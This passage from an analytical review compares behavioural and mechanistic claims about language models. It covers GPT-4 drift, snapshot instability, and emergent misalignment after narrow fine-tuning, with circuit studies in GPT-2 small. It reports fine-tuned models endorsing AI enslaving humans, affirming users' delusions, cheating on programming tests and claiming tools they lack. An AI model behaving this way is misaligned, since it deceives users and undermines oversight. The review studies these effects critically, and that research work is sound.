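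To test this, they gave the same snapshots 500 composite numbers. They report that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 did the reverse. In their view, all four versions were "equally awful" at the task, and the apparent collapse came from testing only primes.

The revised study, which includes composites, supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the test but not their claim that the four versions were equally bad. In March, GPT-4 called only 29.4% of the composites prime, so it was not answering "prime" regardless of the number. Much of the difference between the two results comes from how the composites were chosen. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites in the range, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30,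 to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit.

That shortcut works well on the easier set. About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those composite and everything else prime would get 67% of the composites and all of the primes right, which is about 84% on a balanced test. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March. That score is therefore no evidence that GPT-4 could search for factors, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the last digit.

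The replies give some reason for doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the March version often listed the possible factors and then asserted that none of them worked, without doing any division. According to the revised study, the March version's reasoning was mostly sound in eight replies picked at random, apart from arithmetic mistakes. But in one published example, the model concludes that 4323 is prime after writing that 4323 divided by 3 is "1441 with a remainder", when the answer is exactly 1441.

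The drop in accuracy does not settle whether GPT-4 lost an ability. When the prompt did not ask for steps, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 51.0%, compared with a drop of 33 points when it did. Most of the larger drop therefore seems to come from the June version not writing out any steps. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability. This is plausible and fits the programming results, where the code was no worse once the researchers had removed the extra text. But neither side published a prompt that restored the June version's accuracy on primes.

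Claims about capability are also harder to refute than claims about behaviour. One well-run test can refute a claim about how often a model succeeds with a given prompt. But if the claim is that some suitable prompt would work, a failure with one prompt leaves all the others untried. Capabilities may therefore look more stable partly because claims about them are weaker. The distinction may not matter much to users. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a program built on GPT-4 can stop working when the model's behaviour changes, even if the capability is still there.

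### ChatGPT-5 tested twice under one name

A more recent case involves a model name without a date. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) examines how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations. Graders recorded eight kinds of behaviour in ChatGPT's replies and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. Four were harmful, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four were helpful, such as disagreeing and suggesting professional help.

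They compared their own tests from early October 2025 with results that SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, had collected in mid-August. Both sets of results came from a model named "gpt-5-chat-latest", used the same 14 opening prompts, and were graded by a version of GPT-5. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. The claim that this model encourages delusions more than it discourages them was therefore true in August but false in October.

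The researchers ran only fourteen conversations per date and did not repeat each test on the same day to see how much the results vary by chance. But a hundredfold change in the ratio is hard to attribute to chance. A change in the simulated user or in the grading would probably have affected GPT-4o too, but its results under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest" were roughly the same on both dates. The researchers could not tell what OpenAI had changed. It could have been the model itself or the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places before each conversation.

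Even on the same date, models with the same name behaved differently depending on how they were accessed. Most researchers use an API, which lets their own software query a model, whereas most of the public uses the ChatGPT website or app. OpenAI's documentation says these two names exist so researchers can test the models in ChatGPT. In the October tests, however, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and suggested outside help only one-fortieth as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the API version behaved better. We can therefore infer little from an August API test about what ChatGPT's users saw that month.

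### A dated snapshot with opposite results

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a case in which this kind of change apparently occurred despite the use of a snapshot, which should prevent it. The judge was GPT-4o's snapshot of 6 August 2024. Another model, DeepSeek-chat, answered questions using one of 11 strategies, such as reasoning step by step, and GPT-4o compared each answer with one written under a fixed strategy. Strategies that won became more likely to be used in later rounds.

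Liu wanted to know whether training on one type of task changes which strategies the system prefers on another. The measure is

γ = ‖w(A→B) − w(B)‖ / ‖w(B)‖

where w(B) is the list of strategy weights after training on task type B alone, w(A→B) is the list after training on A and then B, and the double bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector. If training on A makes no difference, γ is 0. Eight runs in May 2026 gave values from 0.74 to 1.74 when text tasks came first, with an average of 1.18. Eight runs in June, with the same procedure and the same snapshot name, all gave exactly 0.

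The paper infers from the results that OpenAI silently updated the snapshot, and calls this the only plausible explanation, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Liu reached GPT-4o through a proxy, a third-party service that passes requests on, so the proxy could have changed instead. The program also picks strategies at random, so the two lists of weights should differ a little even if the judge has no preference. Eight exact zeros look more like a fault that stopped the judge's verdicts from reaching the program. Elsewhere the paper excludes a GPT-4o result in which two measures were both exactly zero, and calls it a data artefact.

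A later test makes an update even less likely. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot name through a different service, five times with each of two rules for updating the weights. The effect was strong in all ten runs. If OpenAI did change the snapshot, either it changed it back within weeks or the two services reached different versions. (The paper calls one rerun a replication through OpenAI's official API, but also lists the lack of such a replication as a limitation.) The case gives more support to the claim that a date in a model's name doesn't prove which model answered than to the claim that OpenAI altered a snapshot.

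### How large a change has to be before a test can detect it

None of these three studies reported the smallest change it could reliably detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) describes how to work this out. The method starts with a null test, in which the researcher tests an unchanged model twice and compares the results. Any difference must be noise, so a change has to be larger than these differences usually are to count as real.

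Kaplan used two small open models and versions of them given further training on known material. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would turn down more resources or influence than its task required. Another model classified the replies. Across 40 model configurations, two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

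From the same data, Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning switched on, and 8 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16% of the noise, so a better one would have helped little.

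By this standard, GPT-4's fall on the prime-number test is far too large to be noise, but its 4.5-point fall on the medical exam is borderline. If every exam answer that changed went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of that fall is about 1.9 points, and the exam would reliably detect only falls of about 5 points or more.

Chen and colleagues included a simple null test in their opinion survey by running the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 twice each. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, the answers to 27% of the questions changed, so most of that change must reflect the update.

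Kaplan did not test closed models or provider updates, so the method has not yet been shown to detect the kind of change that Kirgis and Liu reported. It also can't identify the cause of a change. If Liu had repeated the June runs on the same day, all of them would probably have given zero again, and a null test would have passed.

### What fixing a snapshot secures

If the provider keeps its promise, a snapshot fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A change in the weights then can't explain a changed result. The snapshot also makes the behavioural claim more exact, because M, the model in question, is a particular set of weights instead of a product name. The researcher is still responsible for the other terms of the claim.

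Individual replies will still vary by chance. GPT-3.5's inconsistent answers occurred within single snapshots, even with a setting that kept randomness low. Hardware and software can also affect results. When Kaplan ran identical weights on different rented servers, the scores varied by up to about 3 points.

Settings can affect a model's answers more than an update or a change of server. On the questions about resources and influence, the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B gave the desired answer 96% of the time with reasoning on and 83% with it off, using the same weights. That 13-point gap is about four times the largest difference between servers. A researcher who records the snapshot but not the reasoning setting omits something that affects the result more than some updates do. The same goes for the system prompt and for whether the researcher used the API or the app.

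Snapshots also don't last. In 2023, AI as Normal Technology noted that OpenAI kept them for only a few months and expected developers to move on to newer ones. While a snapshot is available, researchers can settle a dispute by asking it new questions. The argument about primes could progress because the critics and the original researchers could both still test the March version of GPT-4 on composites after the first results came out. Once a provider withdraws a snapshot, outsiders can only reanalyse saved replies. They can apply a different scoring rule, as in the programming task, but they can't test a claim about the model by asking it new questions.

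Anyone can keep a copy of an open model's weights and test it again years later. Outsiders study mechanisms mostly in open models, whereas many of the best-known behavioural claims are about commercial models that change or disappear when a company updates its product. The choice of models therefore gives mechanistic accounts an advantage unrelated to their accuracy, and may explain some of the apparent difference in stability between the two kinds of claim.

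## Behaviour after further training on a narrow task

Outsiders rarely learn what a company changed in a model update. Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what they added, and if the model is open, they can also compare its activations before and after. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning on one narrow task sometimes makes a model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects, a surprising side effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers have studied both this behaviour and its possible causes inside the model, so behavioural and mechanistic claims about it can be compared fairly directly.

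### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each reply in the training data was code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, when a user asked for three philosophical thoughts about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

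The main test had eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

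Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None of the three became misaligned in the same way. The third comparison shows that the code alone doesn't cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent that the training examples imply. This is a rough mechanistic account, though they inferred it from behaviour.

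### How much the rate depends on the test

The rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code differs greatly between models. GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time, while the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports almost none from GPT-4o-mini. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found more misalignment on all six of their tests. They then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code with both seeds. Three others, including Llama-3.1-70B, showed a significant effect with only one seed.

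The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but about 42% of its answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Size still mattered, since only 0 to 9% of answers from the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family were misaligned after medical training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments, the correlation between size and misalignment was stronger for medical training (0.90) than for code (0.67).

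The rate also depends on the choice of questions. Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions partly because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, compared with 20% on those eight.

The format of the answer can also change the rate of misalignment. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, every model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers, including some models that had shown no misalignment on the ordinary questions. The format of the training data can affect it too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training examples so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average.

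Li and colleagues also made 200 variations of each of the eight questions by adding a few random tokens to the end. They scored answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were, and averaged the scores of 30 answers to each variation. The average spread was between 51.5 and 74.1 points, depending on the model. Chance could explain a good part of this. If half the answers to a question score 0 and half score 100, an average of 30 answers has a standard error of about 9 points, and the highest and lowest of 200 such averages will typically be about 50 points apart even if the added tokens do nothing. But chance can't explain all of the spread, because the researchers could partly predict the changes from the base model's activations.

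In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and separately measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and telling users what they want to hear. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour often differed greatly in the kinds they showed. Domingues and colleagues also cite a finding by Gupta and colleagues that the measured rate for identical answers changes substantially with a different judge or cut-off.

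An independent team has confirmed that further training on insecure code makes GPT-4o more likely to give harmful answers. The 20% figure applies only to one set of questions and one scoring rule.

### A shared direction in the activations

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for something that misaligned models have in common internally. They averaged the activations at a given layer over many answers and subtracted one average from another:

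v = (average activation for misaligned answers) − (average activation for aligned answers)

The result, v, is a direction in activation space. Adding it to the activations of an ordinary model made the model misaligned. Removing the component of the activations along v made several misaligned models better aligned, including some trained on different data from the model from which v was extracted.

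The researchers also compared directions from different fine-tuned models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Li and colleagues report that most of the values in that study were above 0.8. But the study's best-known training sets all consisted of advice: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Li and colleagues trained two larger base models on a wider range of data.

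| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
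| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

In a space with 5,000 dimensions, typical for models of this size, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. The medical and insecure-code directions are therefore almost unrelated. Rewriting the medical advice as code without changing its content lowered the similarity to 0.46.

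Transferring a direction between these models could even increase misalignment. Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The increase is odd, because removing a direction unrelated to the medical one should have had little effect. Li and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove a random direction, so the increase may partly reflect general damage to the model's safe behaviour.

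Averaging also picks up any other difference between the two groups of answers, such as style. If the insecure-code model's misaligned answers look more like code, its direction will partly represent code. The low similarities refute the claim that this method finds the same direction in every misaligned model, but don't prove that the models produce harmful answers by different mechanisms.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

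OpenAI's researchers could examine GPT-4o itself. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned it on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these training sets caused misalignment. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction. (How far researchers can trust such features is a separate question.)

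The researchers started with 2.1 million features and measured how active each one was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning. They kept the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most, added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o, and selected the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. To rule out effects from breaking the model, they limited the strength of each intervention so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

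The most powerful feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature alone also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

This can be reconciled with the near-zero similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions in Olmo, because two fine-tuned models can share an increase in one feature even if most of their other changes differ. Wang and colleagues did find such differences. Obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and the insecure-code model had the most unusual pattern. The two studies also used different base models, which may explain why their findings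 differ.

Li and colleagues object to the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. They found that a fine-tuned model's answers were more harmful when the question was closer to the training examples, as measured by the base model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. The link for single questions is probably weaker, because they appear to have averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions, and they report results from the best layer for each model. When they instead instructed models to be evil, the correlation was inconsistent, at −0.66 for one model and 0.69 for another.

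This is good evidence against a persona that takes over completely on every question. It is weaker evidence against persona features, because a feature can be more active on some questions than on others. Fine-tuning might strengthen the toxic persona feature mainly on questions that resemble the training data.

### Internal changes before visible ones

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of incorrect examples reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject.

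The same happened when they trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tests. The model scored 0% on the main test of 44 questions, but the feature was more active than in a comparison model. Other tests showed that the cheating model was also more deceptive, for example by claiming to have used tools that it didn't have, so the feature's activity reflected a change that the main test missed.

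Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early to prevent misalignment. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the programming task before its misalignment became statistically significant. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which kept improving at the task after misalignment appeared. Even where early stopping seems to work, some misalignment may be present without being statistically significant. The toxic persona results suggest that a model could pass a behavioural test after the relevant internal change had begun, though nobody has shown this for the models that Schreiber and Goldstein stopped early.

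### The same attention heads in three models

A direction describes a pattern in the activations but doesn't identify the components that produce it. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for those components in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice.

They computed a misalignment direction for each copy. Then they patched the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model, and measured how far this moved the original's activations in that direction. They ranked 368 heads by this measure. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings had been random and independent, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would have been about one in a thousand.

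To test whether the heads affected behaviour, they reset the top five in each copy to the values the original model would have produced, then had the copy write new answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned.

| Training data | 168 questions, no reset | Nine questions, no reset | Nine questions, top five heads reset | Nine questions, random heads reset |
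|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 26.8% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 34.5% | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 27.3% | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Resetting the top heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the financial and sports models. In the medical model it removed less than half, and its advantage over resetting random heads was 10.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 20.2). The heads contribute to the behaviour but are not the whole mechanism.

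The researchers then swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between copies and measured how much more probability a copy gave to a fixed misaligned answer than to a fixed aligned one. On average, heads from another copy restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the copy's own heads. The heads are therefore largely interchangeable by this measure, which doesn't test the answers a copy writes itself.

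The first two columns also show how much the behavioural rate depends on the questions. The same models had rates 12 to 16 points higher on the nine questions than on the 168. A higher rate is unsurprising because the nine came from a set that included a question only if the medical model had given both a suitable misaligned answer and a suitable aligned one.

Some of the overlap may also arise because certain heads have a large influence on later layers after any fine-tuning, harmful or not. Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth copy on good medical advice, but they don't report which of its heads ranked highest. They also didn't repeat the training with other random seeds, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments changing the seed sometimes made the behaviour disappear.

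### Whether fine-tuning builds anything new

The idea that fine-tuning often repurposes a model's existing mechanisms is older than emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues cite Hao et al. (2020), Prakash et al. (2024) and Lee et al. (2024) as evidence for it, and they explain their own results in the same way. On their account, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make bad advice more probable, and the model takes on the rest of their behaviour too.

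If this account is right, researchers should be able to find the relevant features before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations, and the features it found still worked in the fine-tuned versions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by identifying a small set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, then testing their effect against random directions. This is stronger evidence than finding a direction in a model that is already misaligned, because the training might have created that direction.

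The effect is easy to reverse, which also seems to support the account. Wang and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on a little over 100 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, reduced it to 0.5%.

But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show that this kind of result can depend on superficial details. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were similar in length, the second round made the model misaligned again, and according to the abstract the rapid recovery largely disappeared too.

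Rao and colleagues also tested a mechanistic claim by Turner and colleagues, who had fine-tuned a model by training a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Turner and colleagues found that these weights changed direction sharply at about the time the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn in the first phase of training but not in later phases, when behaviour also changed. The turn is therefore not a reliable sign of misalignment. Rao and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from one base model and one type of advice, and it counts against this sign more than against persona features.

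### Comparing the behaviour with the account of it

Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues in which a tiny adapter on a single part of the network was enough to cause misalignment. In one 14-billion-parameter model, 40% of answers became misaligned while 99% stayed coherent. Because a small internal change produced a large change in behaviour, this result, like those above, might suggest that the mechanism is more stable than the behaviour.

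However, this only shows that the behaviour is sensitive to that internal change. A fair comparison has to test both the behavioural claim and the mechanistic claim with the same change.

Changing the training data from bad advice to insecure code is one such test. The general behavioural claim, that narrow harmful training makes a model more harmful elsewhere, held in GPT-4o and a few large open models but failed in many smaller ones. The claim that misaligned models share one direction held across different advice topics but failed for insecure code in Olmo. The claim about the toxic persona feature held for both advice and code in GPT-4o. Outsiders can't check that claim because OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's activations private, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein could repeat the behavioural test.

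Li and colleagues tested whether a misalignment direction of the kind Soligo and colleagues described could predict which variations of a question would get more harmful answers. For random added tokens, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.69 across three models, and for paraphrases it ranged from 0.15 to 0.24. A new direction they fitted specifically to predict harmful answers did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. So when changes to a question made the answers more or less harmful, the original direction usually explained little of the difference.

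Most of the evidence for shared mechanisms also comes from copies of one base model. These copies start with identical weights, and fine-tuning changes them only slightly. The 300th number in an activation therefore represents much the same thing in each copy, and the third head in layer 18 has much the same function. Similar training on similar data is likely to affect similar parts of each copy. When a direction has the same effect in several copies, this may show only that their base model is easily misaligned in one particular way.

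Unrelated models have no such correspondence between their activations, so researchers can't simply copy a direction from one to another, but they can look for the same pattern in each. Li and colleagues found high similarity between advice-trained copies of Olmo and, separately, between copies of Qwen trained on advice and on unpopular tastes, which suggests that this convergence is not peculiar to one base model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that, in every model tested, misaligned training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions, and weakened features for refusal and empathy. The researchers sorted these features by hand, and most of the features that changed had no obvious connection to alignment. These results support the broad claim that similar kinds of features change in different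 models, but not the more precise claim that a particular direction or set of heads is responsible.

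## Circuits found for simple language tasks

Emergent misalignment is a broad and loosely defined behaviour, so it is hard to say what a full account of it would contain. Most research on circuits has used much simpler tasks, in which a small open model has to supply one word. This lets researchers patch every component in turn, and lets others search for the same circuit in another model or with another method.

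### The indirect object task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John were at the shop, and John gave a drink to". The model is an early one from OpenAI, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

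Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. The researchers measured the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences. Its average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigned some probability to words other than the two names.

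Other studies report different success rates for the same model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) found 100% accuracy on 100 test sentences of their own, even though they used a stricter test in which the right name had to be the most probable of all tokens, not just more probable than the other name. The claim "GPT-2 small can identify indirect objects" is therefore as incomplete as "GPT-3 can do arithmetic".

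### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the remaining name. Wang and colleagues claim that three main groups of attention heads do roughly this.

| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat |
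| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | The last word, "to" | The second "John" | Stop the name movers from attending to "John" |
| Name mover heads | The last word, "to" | "Mary" | Copy "Mary" to the output |

The circuit has four more groups of heads. Previous token heads and induction heads work in pairs to detect the repeated name in another way. A previous token head records, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it, and an induction head at the second "John" finds that record. Negative name movers lower the score of the right name, which may keep the model's predictions from being overconfident. Backup name movers copy the right name if the ordinary name movers are missing. In total, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

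The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a more selective version of activation patching. Path patching replaces a head's output only along its direct route to a chosen target, which excludes effects that pass through other heads. The replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names.

Patching any of three heads sharply reduced the logit difference when the output was the target. These heads attended mostly to "Mary". To check that they copied names in general, the researchers simulated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then made these three heads, called name movers, the target and found four S-inhibition heads that steered the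 name movers' attention, mostly by passing on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Making the S-inhibition heads the target led to the heads that detect the repeated name.

Surprisingly, when the researchers removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads had started to copy the name. A researcher who looked only at the model's answers after the removal would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

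### How well the circuit fits the model

In the first of three tests of their account, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average value. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference, but a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model. This test therefore can't show that those heads belong in the account.

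Second, they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the two should get worse by the same amount. This held when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit must therefore leave out something that the model can use. It also doesn't explain the multilayer perceptrons, which the researchers left running. When they removed every perceptron layer except the first, the model failed at the task.

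Third, they used the account to predict a failure. If the model discards repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one about John's gift. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

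The account, though incomplete, correctly predicted where the behavioural claim would fail. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found the sentences where it fails without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover.

### The same steps carried out by different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using versions saved during training. The four tasks were identifying indirect objects, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and Greater-Than, which involves completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

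In the 160-million-parameter model, different heads performed the same step at different points in training. One head started to act as a name mover after the model had seen about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. In the Greater-Than task, the main head that picks out the next item in a sequence lost this function towards the end of training, just as another head gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

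To test whether the algorithm had also changed, the researchers measured how much each step of the indirect object circuit depended on the expected type of head:

share explained = (effect of removing the expected heads) / (effect of removing everything that could influence that step)

One measure was the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers, divided by the influence of all the earlier components that feed into the name movers. Such shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They didn't change dramatically even when individual heads lost their function. The same measures were high in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

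One exception was the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model, which had no duplicate token heads, although larger models did. Another was copy suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small they hurt the model by lowering the right name's score, but in Pythia they help because they mainly lower the wrong name's. The circuit for "he" and "she" also still changed considerably late in training, and components changed more abruptly in the two smallest models than in larger ones.

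These results support a claim such as "some heads copy the name that is left" but not "head 6 in layer 4 copies it". The first claim is more stable partly because it is less specific. At each point in training, the researchers looked for whichever heads fitted each role, so a change of heads could not count against the algorithm. The test could still have failed if the expected types of head had stopped explaining the result. Tigges and colleagues traced the algorithm in only one task and one model family, and think harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

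### How much the importance of a connection varies

Researchers now often find circuits with software that scores every connection in the network and keeps the most important ones. These connections are called edges, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the scores and the resulting circuits change. The importance of edge e for a single prompt is

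S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, with e patched from x′) − Y(x)

where x is the prompt, x′ is an altered version of it, and Y is a measure of behaviour such as the logit difference. If the logit difference is 3.5 normally and 3.1 after patching, the edge's score is −0.4. On another sentence, the same edge might score −0.2.

The researchers measured how much an edge's scores varied across prompts by dividing the scores' standard deviation by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, was often about 0.5 when they computed the scores exactly. They did this only for GPT-2 small on two tasks, because exact scores require separate runs of the model for every edge and prompt. Most studies use a faster approximation, edge attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect from the slope of Y instead of carrying out the patch. With this method, the ratio was often above 1.

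Méloux and colleagues conclude that an edge's importance is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". But variation between prompts doesn't by itself make a circuit unreliable. A connection may simply matter more in some sentences than in others, and a circuit search averages over many of them. The standard error of that average, as a fraction of the mean, is

relative standard error = coefficient of variation / √n

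With 100 prompts, the error is 5% of the mean for a ratio of 0.5 and 10% for a ratio of 1.

These small errors can change which edges pass the cut-off, and therefore which circuit is found. Suppose the software keeps every edge whose average score is above the cut-off, and one edge's true average is 2% above it. With a standard error of 5%, that edge will miss the cut-off in about a third of samples. If many edges score near the cut-off, each new set of prompts will give a different circuit, even though the model and its most important connections are the same.

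### Circuits from new or resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect objects, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. They drew prompts at random from the original set 100 times, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit again each time. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts.

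| What changed | Average Jaccard index, all results | Average over the five cases with all three changes | GPT-2 small, indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
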